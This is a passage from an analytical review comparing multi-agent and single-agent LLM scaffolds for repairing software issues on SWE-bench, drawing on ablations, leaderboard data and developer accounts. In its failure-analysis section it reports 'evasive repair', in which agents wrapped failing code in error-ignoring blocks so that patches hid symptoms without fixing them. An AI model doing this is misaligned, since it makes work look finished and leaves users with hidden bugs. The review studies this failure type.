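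The ablation has weaknesses, though. When the Planner takes over a job, the job also moves to the Planner's model, and HyperAgent's design allows a different model for each role. The higher costs could therefore come partly from using a more expensive model for simple work. The ablation also has no version in which one agent does all the jobs. Finally, Lite-1 resolved 24 issues here but no more than 15 in a separate test of its tools, apparently on the same 100 issues. This unexplained difference of at least nine is larger than three of the six losses in the table.

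Phan and colleagues also measured diagnosis separately from repair on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs. HyperAgent identified the faulty code on its first guess for 59.7% of bugs, but correctly fixed only 20.8% of a closely related set. The standard for a correct fix was strict, because it compared the patch's structure with that of the developers' own fix. Even so, much of the difficulty seems to have come after the search, in the hand-off, the editing or both.

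### Where systems without a team go wrong

We can better judge what a hand-off loses if we know how often systems without one make the same mistakes. Liu, Liu and colleagues studied OpenHands, Anthropic's two-tool scaffold and Agentless, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They randomly sampled 150 SWE-bench Verified issues that at least one of the three had failed to resolve. Four annotators read the logs, and at least two of them labelled each issue independently.

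They found 342 failures and sorted them into three phases: locating the fault, writing the fix, and testing and revising it. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.72 and 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Agentless often went wrong early, with a locating error in 51.3% of its failed issues. About half of the two agents' failed issues included an error in testing and revising (49.1% for OpenHands and 51.7% for Anthropic's scaffold). These percentages don't directly compare skill, because Agentless has no testing and revising phase.

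The annotators attributed about 65% of failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the test environment. One type of failure, which they call evasive repair, resembles the imagined SymPy patch. For example, a Django query failed because two of its settings conflicted, and the tool wrapped one of them in code that ignored any error. None of the three systems has separate agents for diagnosis and editing, so patches can hide a symptom even without a hand-off between agents.

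A single agent can also lose track of information that is still in its history. In another Django issue, an agent identified the right error, then ran into an unrelated setup problem and pursued that instead. In other runs, the agent tried to edit code it had already changed. A fair comparison would weigh these losses against the details that summaries leave out, but the study includes no role-split system.

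### The Expert and the Executor

Liu, Liu and colleagues then added a reviewer, the Expert, to OpenHands. The agent doing the repair, the Executor, has to consult the Expert before exploring the project, before writing a fix and whenever it gets stuck. The Expert also reads the Executor's history every 25 rounds and steps in if it finds a problem. The Expert's prompt explains the failure types from the study. This system produced the `dbshell` correction.

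It resolved 24 (22.2%) of the 108 sampled issues that OpenHands had failed. Five of these successes corrected evasive repairs, and six corrected cases in which the agent had misread its own test output.

The study doesn't report the obvious control, a second attempt by the same OpenHands agent with the same model. That agent would probably resolve some of the 108 issues on another try without any reviewer. In AutoCodeRover's three runs on Lite, two more attempts resolved about 7.5% of the issues that one run had failed to resolve. At that rate, OpenHands would resolve about eight of the 108. That is well below the 24 resolved with the Expert, so the Expert probably helped, but OpenHands may vary more from run to run than AutoCodeRover did.

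Liu, Liu and colleagues instead compared their system with OpenHands running on Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, which resolved only seven of the 108. This result is hard to believe. In the published scores mentioned earlier, OpenHands with Sonnet 4 resolved 70.4% of Verified, 87 more issues than the older version, so it must have resolved at least 87 of the 235 issues that the older version failed. At that rate, it would resolve about 40 of a random sample of 108. Something in the set-up, perhaps a limit on the number of rounds, must have lowered the stronger model's score.

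Two more checks would be useful. One is to give the single agent the same list of failure types and tell it to review its own plan, because the Expert's advantage may come from the list, which the researchers developed partly from the issues they tested on. The other is to run the new system on issues that OpenHands had already resolved. A reviewer can talk an agent out of a good plan, and a test on failed issues alone would miss those losses.

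### DeskCheck: making the agent reason through the code

An incomplete message does less harm if the system checks the patch against the code and the issue afterwards. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DeskCheck, which is built around such checks. In programming, desk checking means working through a program by hand to see what it would do, without running it.

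The researchers first examined 7,955 runs from six scaffolds. Agents resolved 69.84% of issues when they reasoned about the code's behaviour in this way and 50.81% when they didn't. The gap could partly reflect differences between models and scaffolds, so the researchers built a system that always reasons this way.

DeskCheck has five sub-agents that work in a set order:

1. The exploring agent reads the project and collects relevant code.
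2. The locating agent follows chains of function calls. For each chain it picks an input, works out step by step what the code would do, and marks the places where the result would be wrong.
3. The repair agent writes a patch, predicts the correct output for several inputs and checks by reasoning whether the patch would produce it.
4. The auditing agent starts with a clean history, lists the requirements in the issue and checks the patch against each one.
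5. The validating agent works out unusual inputs and their correct outputs, turns them into tests and runs them.

If the audit or the tests find a fault, the program sends the patch back for repair. The audit could recover a requirement that an earlier message dropped, as long as the requirement appears in the issue text. Finding a constraint that appears only in the code, like the one in the SymPy example, depends more on the earlier stages.

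An issue from the web browser qutebrowser shows what the locating agent can add. Invalid settings crashed the program, and the issue text mentioned code that loops over the settings. Claude Code therefore tested only seven of eight related functions. The eighth has no such loop but crashes on the same settings. DeskCheck found it by following the calls from the function that loads the settings.

The researchers ran DeskCheck on 731 issues from SWE-bench Pro, with no internet access and with the project's later history removed:

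| Backbone model | Baseline scaffold | Baseline | DeskCheck | Extra cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | mini-SWE-agent | 54.72% | 65.25% | $0.11 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | mini-SWE-agent | 53.08% | 59.37% | $0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 42.82% | 51.16% | $0.28 |

These gains are far too large to be luck. With GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, DeskCheck resolved 49 issues that the baseline did not, and the reverse was true for only three. Liu, Kim and colleagues also ran the control that the Expert study lacks, giving the baselines two more attempts at the 220 issues across the three models that only DeskCheck had resolved. The baselines resolved 37 of them. DeskCheck got no extra attempts at the issues that only the baselines had resolved, so the control, if anything, favours the baselines.

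The ablation used MiniMax-M3 on 100 issues to test whether the gain came from the separate agents or from the reasoning. "Methods found" is the average share of the functions changed in the developers' fix that each version located.

| Version | Resolved | Methods found |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 53% | 57% |
| Five sub-agents, no enforced reasoning | 53% | 59% |
| Reasoning added when locating | 56% | 65% |
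| Also when repairing | 58% | 66% |
| Also when auditing | 61% | 67% |
| Also when validating (full DeskCheck) | 68% | 67% |

Splitting the work among sub-agents added nothing by itself. The gains from individual steps are too small to trust on 100 issues, but the full gain of 15 issues is probably real. Nobody tested the remaining combination, a single agent with one history and the same enforced reasoning, so the sub-agents may still make the reasoning more effective. Most of the improvement in the table seems to have come after diagnosis. Once the locating agent used enforced reasoning, the share of methods found barely changed, while the resolved rate rose by another 12 points.

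Pro's hidden tests also rejected many good patches. On 234 issues that both systems failed with MiniMax-M3, human reviewers judged 94 of DeskCheck's patches and 96 of mini-SWE-agent's to be correct. These rejections affected the two systems about equally, so they don't explain DeskCheck's lead.

### Measuring the diagnosis and the hand-off separately

Of these studies, the DeskCheck paper gives the clearest separate measure of diagnosis on SWE-bench-style issues, because it records the suspected locations before any agent writes a patch. HyperAgent measures diagnosis separately on Java bugs, but its SWE-bench scores cover only the finished patch. In the Expert study, people read logs to separate diagnosis from patching, but only for failed issues, and its count of 24 successes also covers only finished patches.

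The DeskCheck paper also comes close to measuring a hand-off. SWE-Doctor, another repair system, runs tests that reproduce the bug, writes a diagnosis and passes it to mini-SWE-agent, which writes the patch. On 107 Python issues with MiniMax-M3, the diagnoses named an average of 18% of the functions that the developers had changed, but the final patches changed 63% of them. The editing agent evidently found many locations that the diagnoses left out. An incomplete hand-off does much less damage when the receiving agent can also search the code.

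The diagnosis added little to the score, however. With it, mini-SWE-agent resolved 65 of the 107 issues, up from 62 without it. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the figures were 63 and 61. Chance could easily explain both differences.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes several other ways to trace failures in multi-agent systems. One is MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure that experts developed by reading records of runs. A language model then applies the labels to more runs. Researchers trained another tool, AgenTracer, to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure, using runs in which they had replayed events with changes or deliberately inserted errors. Replaying a run with a change gives stronger evidence than a label, because it can show whether changing one message would have changed the outcome.

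*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication problems in discussions between agents, but it focuses on runs that ended in a wrong answer. Labels from failed runs alone can be misleading, because if successful runs contain just as many incomplete messages, those messages may not cause the failures.

For program repair, a direct test would save the diagnosing agent's work and then run the same editing agent several times with different information:

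| What the editing agent receives | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| The diagnosing agent's summary | The system as built |
| The diagnosing agent's full history | What the summary loses, offset by any harm from the longer input |
| A correct diagnosis written from the developers' fix | What better diagnosis could add |

In the imagined SymPy case, the full history would give the editing agent the missing constraint. For the real tool, which stopped at `radsimp.py`, the history would contain the same mistake, so only the correct diagnosis would help. If the editing agent still failed with a correct diagnosis, the problem would be in writing or testing the patch.

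## Why many later agents dropped the roles, and where separate agents returned

Developers have had to choose a design without a test like that. Several well-known teams merged their agents into one in 2024 and 2025, and some explained why. But across the leaderboards, multi-agent systems declined less than these accounts suggest.

### Who still used several agents in mid-2025

Martinez and Franch classified 79 entries on Lite and 99 on Verified, up to 17 July 2025. They recorded how many agents each system had and who controlled the order of work. In the table below, "fixed" means the programmer set the order. "Guided" means the programmer laid out the stages, but the agents could make choices within and between them. "Free" means the agents decided the order themselves.

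| Agents | Workflow | Lite entries | Lite median | Verified entries | Verified median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | 23 | 27.33% | 14 | 24.7% |
| One | Fixed | 0 | – | 4 | 53.7% |
| One | Guided | 16 | 38.16% | 10 | 56.0% |
| One | Free | 10 | 24.84% | 31 | 54.2% |
| Several | Fixed | 8 | 36.66% | 5 | 63.4% |
| Several | Guided | 10 | 31.84% | 15 | 40.6% |
| Several | Free | 2 | 36.5% | 4 | 54.5% |
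| Unclear | Unclear | 10 | 36.66% | 16 | 43.9% |

Lite has 26 single-agent entries and 20 multi-agent entries, and Verified has 45 and 24. Excluding unclear entries, multi-agent systems make up 29% of both leaderboards, so the newer one, Verified, shows no general move away from multiple agents. The share of systems without any agent fell from 33% on Lite to 17% on Verified, while free single agents grew from 14% to 37%. Some of that growth is repetition, because the 99 Verified entries come from only 50 approaches, and a team that tests several models in one scaffold gets an entry for each.

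Guided single agents have the highest median score on Lite, while multi-agent systems with a fixed workflow have the highest on Verified. Martinez and Franch found no statistically significant differences between the groups on Lite. On Verified, the only significant differences were between systems with agents and systems without them. They conclude that no single architecture consistently leads.

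### Why the medians can't rank the designs

The medians mix systems that used very different models. On Lite, the 14 entries that used only GPT-4o have a median of 28.8%, and the 17 that used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet have a median of 41%. The SWE-agent line of single agents rose from 18% with GPT-4 to 56.67% with Claude 4 Sonnet. That 39-point rise is nearly three times the gap between the highest and lowest group medians on Lite.

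Dates matter for the same reason, since older systems ran on older models. AutoCodeRover, from April 2024, pulls down the median of the guided multi-agent group. Small groups are also a problem. The 63.4% median for fixed multi-agent systems on Verified is the score of AgentScope, the middle of only five entries.

A better use of these records is to pick out systems that ran on the same model:

| Leaderboard | Main model | Several agents | Single agent |
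|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | GPT-4o | MASAI, 28.33% | MentatBot, 38% |
| Lite | Claude 4 Sonnet | ExpeRepair, 60.33% | SWE-agent, 56.67% |
| Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AgentScope, 63.4% | OpenHands with several attempts, 60.8% |

AbanteAI's MentatBot reached 38% in June 2024, the month MASAI came out. It resolved 29 more issues than MASAI, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. OpenHands had trailed MASAI with GPT-4o, so whether role-splitting seemed to help in mid-2024 depended on which single agent you compared it with. AbanteAI published little about how MentatBot works, and its lead may come from features unrelated to the number of agents.

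The two later comparisons show the opposite result, with AgentScope and ExpeRepair ahead, but each lead is smaller than one standard error. AgentScope is a true role-split system, with separate agents for reproducing, fixing and testing, and it beat every other Claude 3.5 Sonnet entry on Verified. It also made several attempts per issue and used a specially trained Qwen model to choose among them. ExpeRepair keeps a memory of earlier repairs and samples several patches. The multiple attempts, the trained selector and the repair memory could account for both leads.

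### ByteDance: six agents become one coder and a selector

MarsCode Agent had six roles, from Searcher to Editor. ByteDance's newer system, described in *Trae Agent* (2025), uses one coder agent for the whole repair. The agent has a shell, a file editor, a tool for thinking through a problem in steps, and a tool for signalling that it has finished. Its prompt replaces the separate roles with a list of steps, which are to read the issue, find the relevant files, reproduce the bug, diagnose the cause, write a patch, rerun the reproduction test and summarize the work.

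ByteDance kept the idea behind MarsCode Agent's static route, which voted among several patches, and applied it on a larger scale in Trae Agent. The coder makes several independent attempts, with settings that encourage variety. The program discards duplicates and patches that break existing tests, and a selector agent chooses from the rest.

MarsCode Agent's best Verified entry scored 50%, and Trae Agent reached 75.2% with a mixture of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the models changed as well, the 25-point rise provides almost no evidence about the roles. *Trae Agent* explains its design by saying that a model resolves different issues on different runs, so several complete attempts offer more chances of success. The paper's introduction doesn't discuss MarsCode Agent's roles.

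### AutoCodeRover: two agents, then five, then one

AutoCodeRover's developers gave the fullest explanation. Their first system had one agent that searched the code and summarized what it found, and another that wrote the patch. They chose this split after trying a single agent for both tasks. Ruan recalls in *Introducing Sonar Foundation Agent* that the single agent lost track of code it had read early on and often failed to write a patch. Dividing the work reduced both problems.

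The second version, SpecRover, increased the number of roles to five, adding agents to reproduce the bug, review the patch and select the final one. It scored 51.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.4% for the original.

Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, acquired AutoCodeRover in February 2025, according to NUS Computing. When the team built the Sonar Foundation Agent there, it reconsidered whether newer models still needed the two-stage workflow. The new system is a single agent with a shell, a text editor and the original AutoCodeRover tool for finding classes and functions. The stages remain as advice in the prompt, with more testing and validation than before.

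This change raised the Verified score from about 58% to 70%, or roughly 60 more issues resolved, which is very unlikely to be luck. Because the model stayed the same, this is the best evidence in any of these histories that merging agents can help.

But the new agent can also test its patch and try again, whereas the second agent in the old workflow only wrote a patch from the material it received. Running tests helped other systems with or without separate agents, so it probably accounts for some of the 60 issues. Ruan doesn't report a two-agent version whose second agent could run code, which would have separated the effect of running tests from the effect of using one agent.

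### CodeStory and nFactorial: less tidy histories

CodeStory, which makes the code editor Aide, built a system in 2024 in which each agent was responsible for one class or function, unlike in CodeR or MASAI. According to CodeStory, the agents requested information from one another, with no central planner. Before changing its code, an agent had to justify the change to another agent that stood in for the user. The system ran tests after each edit and used the results to correct mistakes.

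This arrangement divides the project among agents, but the agent that studies a function also edits it. CodeStory wanted to prevent agents from interfering with one another's work. The system resolved 40.3% of Lite (121 issues) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the leaderboard later listed it at 43%. It took about five minutes on an average issue and nearly 15 on harder ones, mostly to gather context.

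CodeStory's later entry, Midwit Agent, scored 62.2% on Verified. Martinez and Franch record only one removal, a tree search, which explores several possible sequences of steps and spends more effort on the promising ones. CodeStory dropped it because runs took too long, but kept the project map, the keyword search and the automatic code checker. Martinez and Franch classify both entries under the same multi-agent design, so their record gives no reason to count CodeStory among the teams that gave up separate agents. The two entries' scores come from different leaderboards, so they can't show which version was better.

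nFactorial, a company with four entries on Verified, changed direction more than once. Its first entry followed a fixed sequence of locating, fixing and analysing, and scored 25.8%. The second had specialized agents, including a Localizer, a Fixer and a Code Editor. For the third, the company merged the Localizer and the Fixer, because passing context between them sometimes lost critical information. Its best entry reached 49.2%. The leaderboard study doesn't trace which model each version used, so the scores can't confirm the diagnosis. Still, nFactorial removed the very hand-off that this comparison is about, between finding the bug and fixing it, while other specialized agents remained.

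Warp, which makes a command-line program for developers, reached a similar view after trying separate agents for testing, planning and reasoning. It found that one main agent was the most consistent and reliable. Its entry scored 71%.

### Can newer models plan and recover by themselves?

Ruan's general explanation is that an agent should have as much freedom as its model can handle. A later experiment at Sonar fits this explanation. When the team turned on extended thinking in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, the score stayed at about 70%. It rose to 75% only after the team cut the most detailed instructions from the prompt and kept the emphasis on testing. The long prompt had apparently made the agent take much the same steps however long it reasoned. The five-point gain is a little under two standard errors, so it is less certain than the gain from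 the new workflow.

Refact.ai, whose agent led Verified in June 2025, also removed a supervising step. In an earlier version, a tool running on the reasoning model o4-mini drafted a patch, criticized it and improved it. The company later removed the criticism step after finding that the agent did better when it ran tests and used the results to decide what to do.

Simple scaffolds also caught up. Salesforce's *TEX* gives 74.4% as the best score with mini-SWE-agent at the end of 2025. Trae Agent had scored only slightly higher that summer, using four models, repeated attempts and a selector.

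But newer models still fail to recover in ways that a program could prevent. The DeskCheck study by Liu and colleagues gives an example from Ansible, a tool for managing servers. The patch had to add a function that raises an error when it runs in a parent process. mini-SWE-agent, running on MiniMax-M3, wrote the function with the wrong condition. It spent 14 steps trying to set up a test, gave up, and submitted the patch without running it. The patch passed two of the five hidden tests. DeskCheck started with the same faulty patch, reasoned through what the code would do, found that the error would not appear when it should, and corrected the condition.

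Agents often skip this kind of reasoning. They did so in about two-thirds of the runs Liu and colleagues examined, and in the ablation the score rose only when the program enforced the reasoning. Better models may have reduced the need for a separate agent at each stage, but a person or program may still have to require a check.

### Did longer contexts remove the need to divide?

AutoCodeRover's early trouble is good evidence that difficulty with long contexts was one reason for splitting roles in 2024. The single agent failed to retain what it had read, and a summary from a separate agent helped. Ruan reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 handle long contexts and follow instructions significantly better, and gives this as the reason a single agent became practical.

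Large context windows already existed in 2024, so the main change was in how well models used the material in them. Sonar's comparison doesn't isolate that change, because the team never ran the same model with both short and long histories.

Some developers still think long histories are a problem. Lingxi, a multi-agent entry on the leaderboards, is based on the argument that earlier discussion comes to dominate a single agent's prompt and dilutes the information it needs. It therefore uses several small agents, each given only what its job requires. BOAD's shorter inputs and higher score on newer issues give this argument some support. But mini-SWE-agent does well without trimming anything from its history, so dilution seems to be a modest handicap for current models on bugs that an agent can fix in a few dozen steps.

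### Models trained to work alone

Training may also explain why later agents dropped the roles. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. A model that practises alone in a loop with a shell may become especially good at working that way. Vibe Kanban made roughly this argument about Claude. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider trend in which developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and recovery into the model instead of leaving them to the program around it.

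Several groups have trained repair models on a single agent's runs. Nebius, an AI cloud company, trained a Qwen model on successful runs of SWE-agent and reached 40.6% on Verified. The SWE-agent team trained another Qwen model on runs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced in that scaffold. A model trained on such runs also learns their format, in which one agent has one history and one set of tools.

Training can take other forms, however. Meta's SWE-RL used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model to produce code changes by reasoning, then tested it in a fixed pipeline adapted from Agentless, where it scored 41.2%. Co-PatcheR specialized further, training three copies of a Qwen model for different jobs, and reached 46%. The methods can't be ranked by these scores because the models differ in size and starting ability, but training for separate jobs was clearly workable.

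Co-PatcheR uses specialist models, but one of them both locates the bug and writes the patch, because its developers thought both jobs required understanding the issue and the code. The other two models write tests.

Kimi-Dev, a repair model from 2025, combines the two approaches. Its developers trained bug fixing and test writing as separate skills, then transferred them to an agent that works through a repair step by step. The jobs are separate during training, but one agent can then use both skills without a hand-off. Some of the 2024 roles may have moved into training in this way. The success of single agents in 2026 therefore doesn't show that dividing the work was a bad idea for models that had never had such practice.

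If the training explanation is right, a role split should hurt a model trained in a single loop more than one trained in separate stages. Running models like Kimi-Dev and Co-PatcheR's with and without a role split would test this.

### Do extra agents cost more than they return?

Developers mention several problems besides token use. According to Martinez and Franch, the OpenHands team found it hard to design a structure in which each agent had clear responsibilities and suitable tools, to preserve context between agents, and to maintain all the agents' code and prompts. Maintenance matters more when models change every few months. A team with one agent has one prompt to revise for a new model, while SpecRover's developers would have had five.

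Separate agents also have to coordinate, which a single agent never has to do. In the MAST study of 200 runs from six multi-agent systems, including HyperAgent, the most frequent problems were breakdowns in communication and coordination between agents. The study doesn't show how often a single agent would have failed on the same tasks for some other reason.

Token costs vary too much among role-split systems to be a general objection to them. Debate among six agents was several times as expensive as a single agent, but BOAD's team cost hardly more than a single agent on Verified, and DeskCheck used only 7.6% more tokens on average than its baselines. Developers who dropped the roles didn't necessarily spend less, either. ByteDance's Trae Agent generates several complete repairs for each issue and then selects one, so ByteDance evidently didn't merge the roles to save money, though it may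 have judged that the money was better spent on more attempts.

Improvement in models is the best supported of the four explanations, mainly because Sonar held the model fixed and its developers remembered why they had split the work. The use of long contexts is probably part of that improvement and is hard to separate from it. Training in single loops probably also helped, but the evidence is circumstantial. Cost explains some teams' choices better than others.

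### Sub-agents for search and review

Separate agents began to return in 2025, usually under the control of a main agent. In Refact.ai's system, a typical example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the repair. It decided whether to call a sub-agent, which used a debugger to investigate a script, and whether to call a planning tool, which ran on a different model. Guo and colleagues list coordinating sub-agents as an ordinary responsibility of the software around a model, alongside saving its state and recovering from errors.

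In CodeR, the agent that located the fault handed over the job and played no further part. A search sub-agent reports back to a main agent, which keeps the job throughout. On the Django login bug, the main agent would open the function itself before changing it, so it would see the lines about logging in by email even if the sub-agent's message omitted them. A wrong answer from the sub-agent could still mislead the main agent.

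Review sub-agents also differ in that they start from an existing plan or patch. They can miss a fault or raise a false alarm, but the main agent keeps its own analysis of the bug and can respond to their objections.

The measured effects are positive, but they rarely show how much the sub-agent itself contributed. This was true of BOAD's team and of the Expert that reviewed OpenHands' work. DeskCheck found 66% of the functions that needed changes, against 46% for mini-SWE-agent and 38% for Claude Code. Here too, most of the advantage probably came from the enforced reasoning.

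### Parallel attempts and a selector

Another kind of multi-agent system has several agents attempt the same repair. Each agent diagnoses the bug, edits the code and tests the result in its own history, and a selector compares the finished patches. No agent depends on another's diagnosis, so a poor summary from one can't spoil another's edit.

Zencoder, which makes a coding assistant, had four agents work on each issue in parallel, with different models and tools, and used OpenAI's o3-mini to choose among the results. It scored 70% on Verified. *CodeMonkeys* (2025) describes a system that samples many attempts. In each attempt, the agent develops a patch and a test script together, so it can use a failed test to change the patch and use the patch to improve the test.

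The independent developer Alex Sima built 13 arrangements of agents named after technology companies. "Amazon" was a tree with a manager at the top, "Facebook" a web of connected agents without a hierarchy, and "Apple" a set of small competing teams. According to Martinez and Franch, the experiment suggests that competing teams help because they produce more varied solutions. This supports making more attempts at a problem, whether or not the agents have specialized roles. Sima's entry scored 27.67% on SWE-bench Lite, which was not exceptional.

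Choosing the right patch from several candidates is the difficult part. *Trae Agent* tested two earlier selection methods that prompt a model to compare patches. On average, they beat a random choice by only 3.17% and 1.06%, while a perfect choice among ten candidates would have beaten it by 20.80%. As the number of candidates grew, both methods improved at first and then got worse, because similar patches became harder to tell apart.

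Trae Agent's selector therefore works more like a programmer, reading the code around each patch, generating tests and examining the results. In the leaderboard version, it first checks whether the most common patch behaves as the issue requires. If it can't tell, several selectors vote on the remaining candidates. This approach raised the resolved rate by an average of 10.22% over the earlier methods, with and without Trae Agent's step for discarding bad patches, and the advantage lasted as the number of candidates grew. The paper's introduction doesn't specify whether this figure is relative or in percentage points. Either way, it is stronger evidence for an additional agent than most of the 2024 papers offered, because the competing selectors chose among patches from the same models.

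Repeated attempts are still expensive, and some researchers are trying to avoid starting each one from scratch. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reports a method that cuts the cost of sampling on Verified by up to 17.4% while keeping the score the same or raising it by up to 3.8%. It works with different scaffolds and doesn't need a model to judge the attempts. If these savings hold up, developers will have even less reason to divide one repair among several agents instead of paying for another complete attempt.

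### Agent teams in coding products

Commercial coding tools have brought back separate agents. In Claude Code, a main agent can start sub-agents with their own conversation histories, and Anthropic has since added teams of agents that can message one another. Other products let a developer run several agents at once on separate copies of a project.

These teams suit work that can be split into fairly independent pieces. One agent might update a website's payment page while another writes documentation or investigates an unrelated failure. Each agent can both diagnose and edit within its own piece. When two pieces touch the same code, the agents can still make conflicting decisions, which was Yan's main objection in 2025. A typical SWE-bench fix is too small to divide this way.

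SWE-bench is therefore a poor test of the work that sub-agents in products are designed for, and a product's overall score can't isolate their contribution. The available results are consistent with sub-agents having a small effect on repairs of this size. With Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code scored slightly lower on Verified than mini-SWE-agent. A main agent that can fix a bug in a few steps has little reason to use sub-agents, so Claude Code may rarely have used them. Measuring their value would require running the same product with and without sub-agents, on tasks large enough for the main agent to use them.
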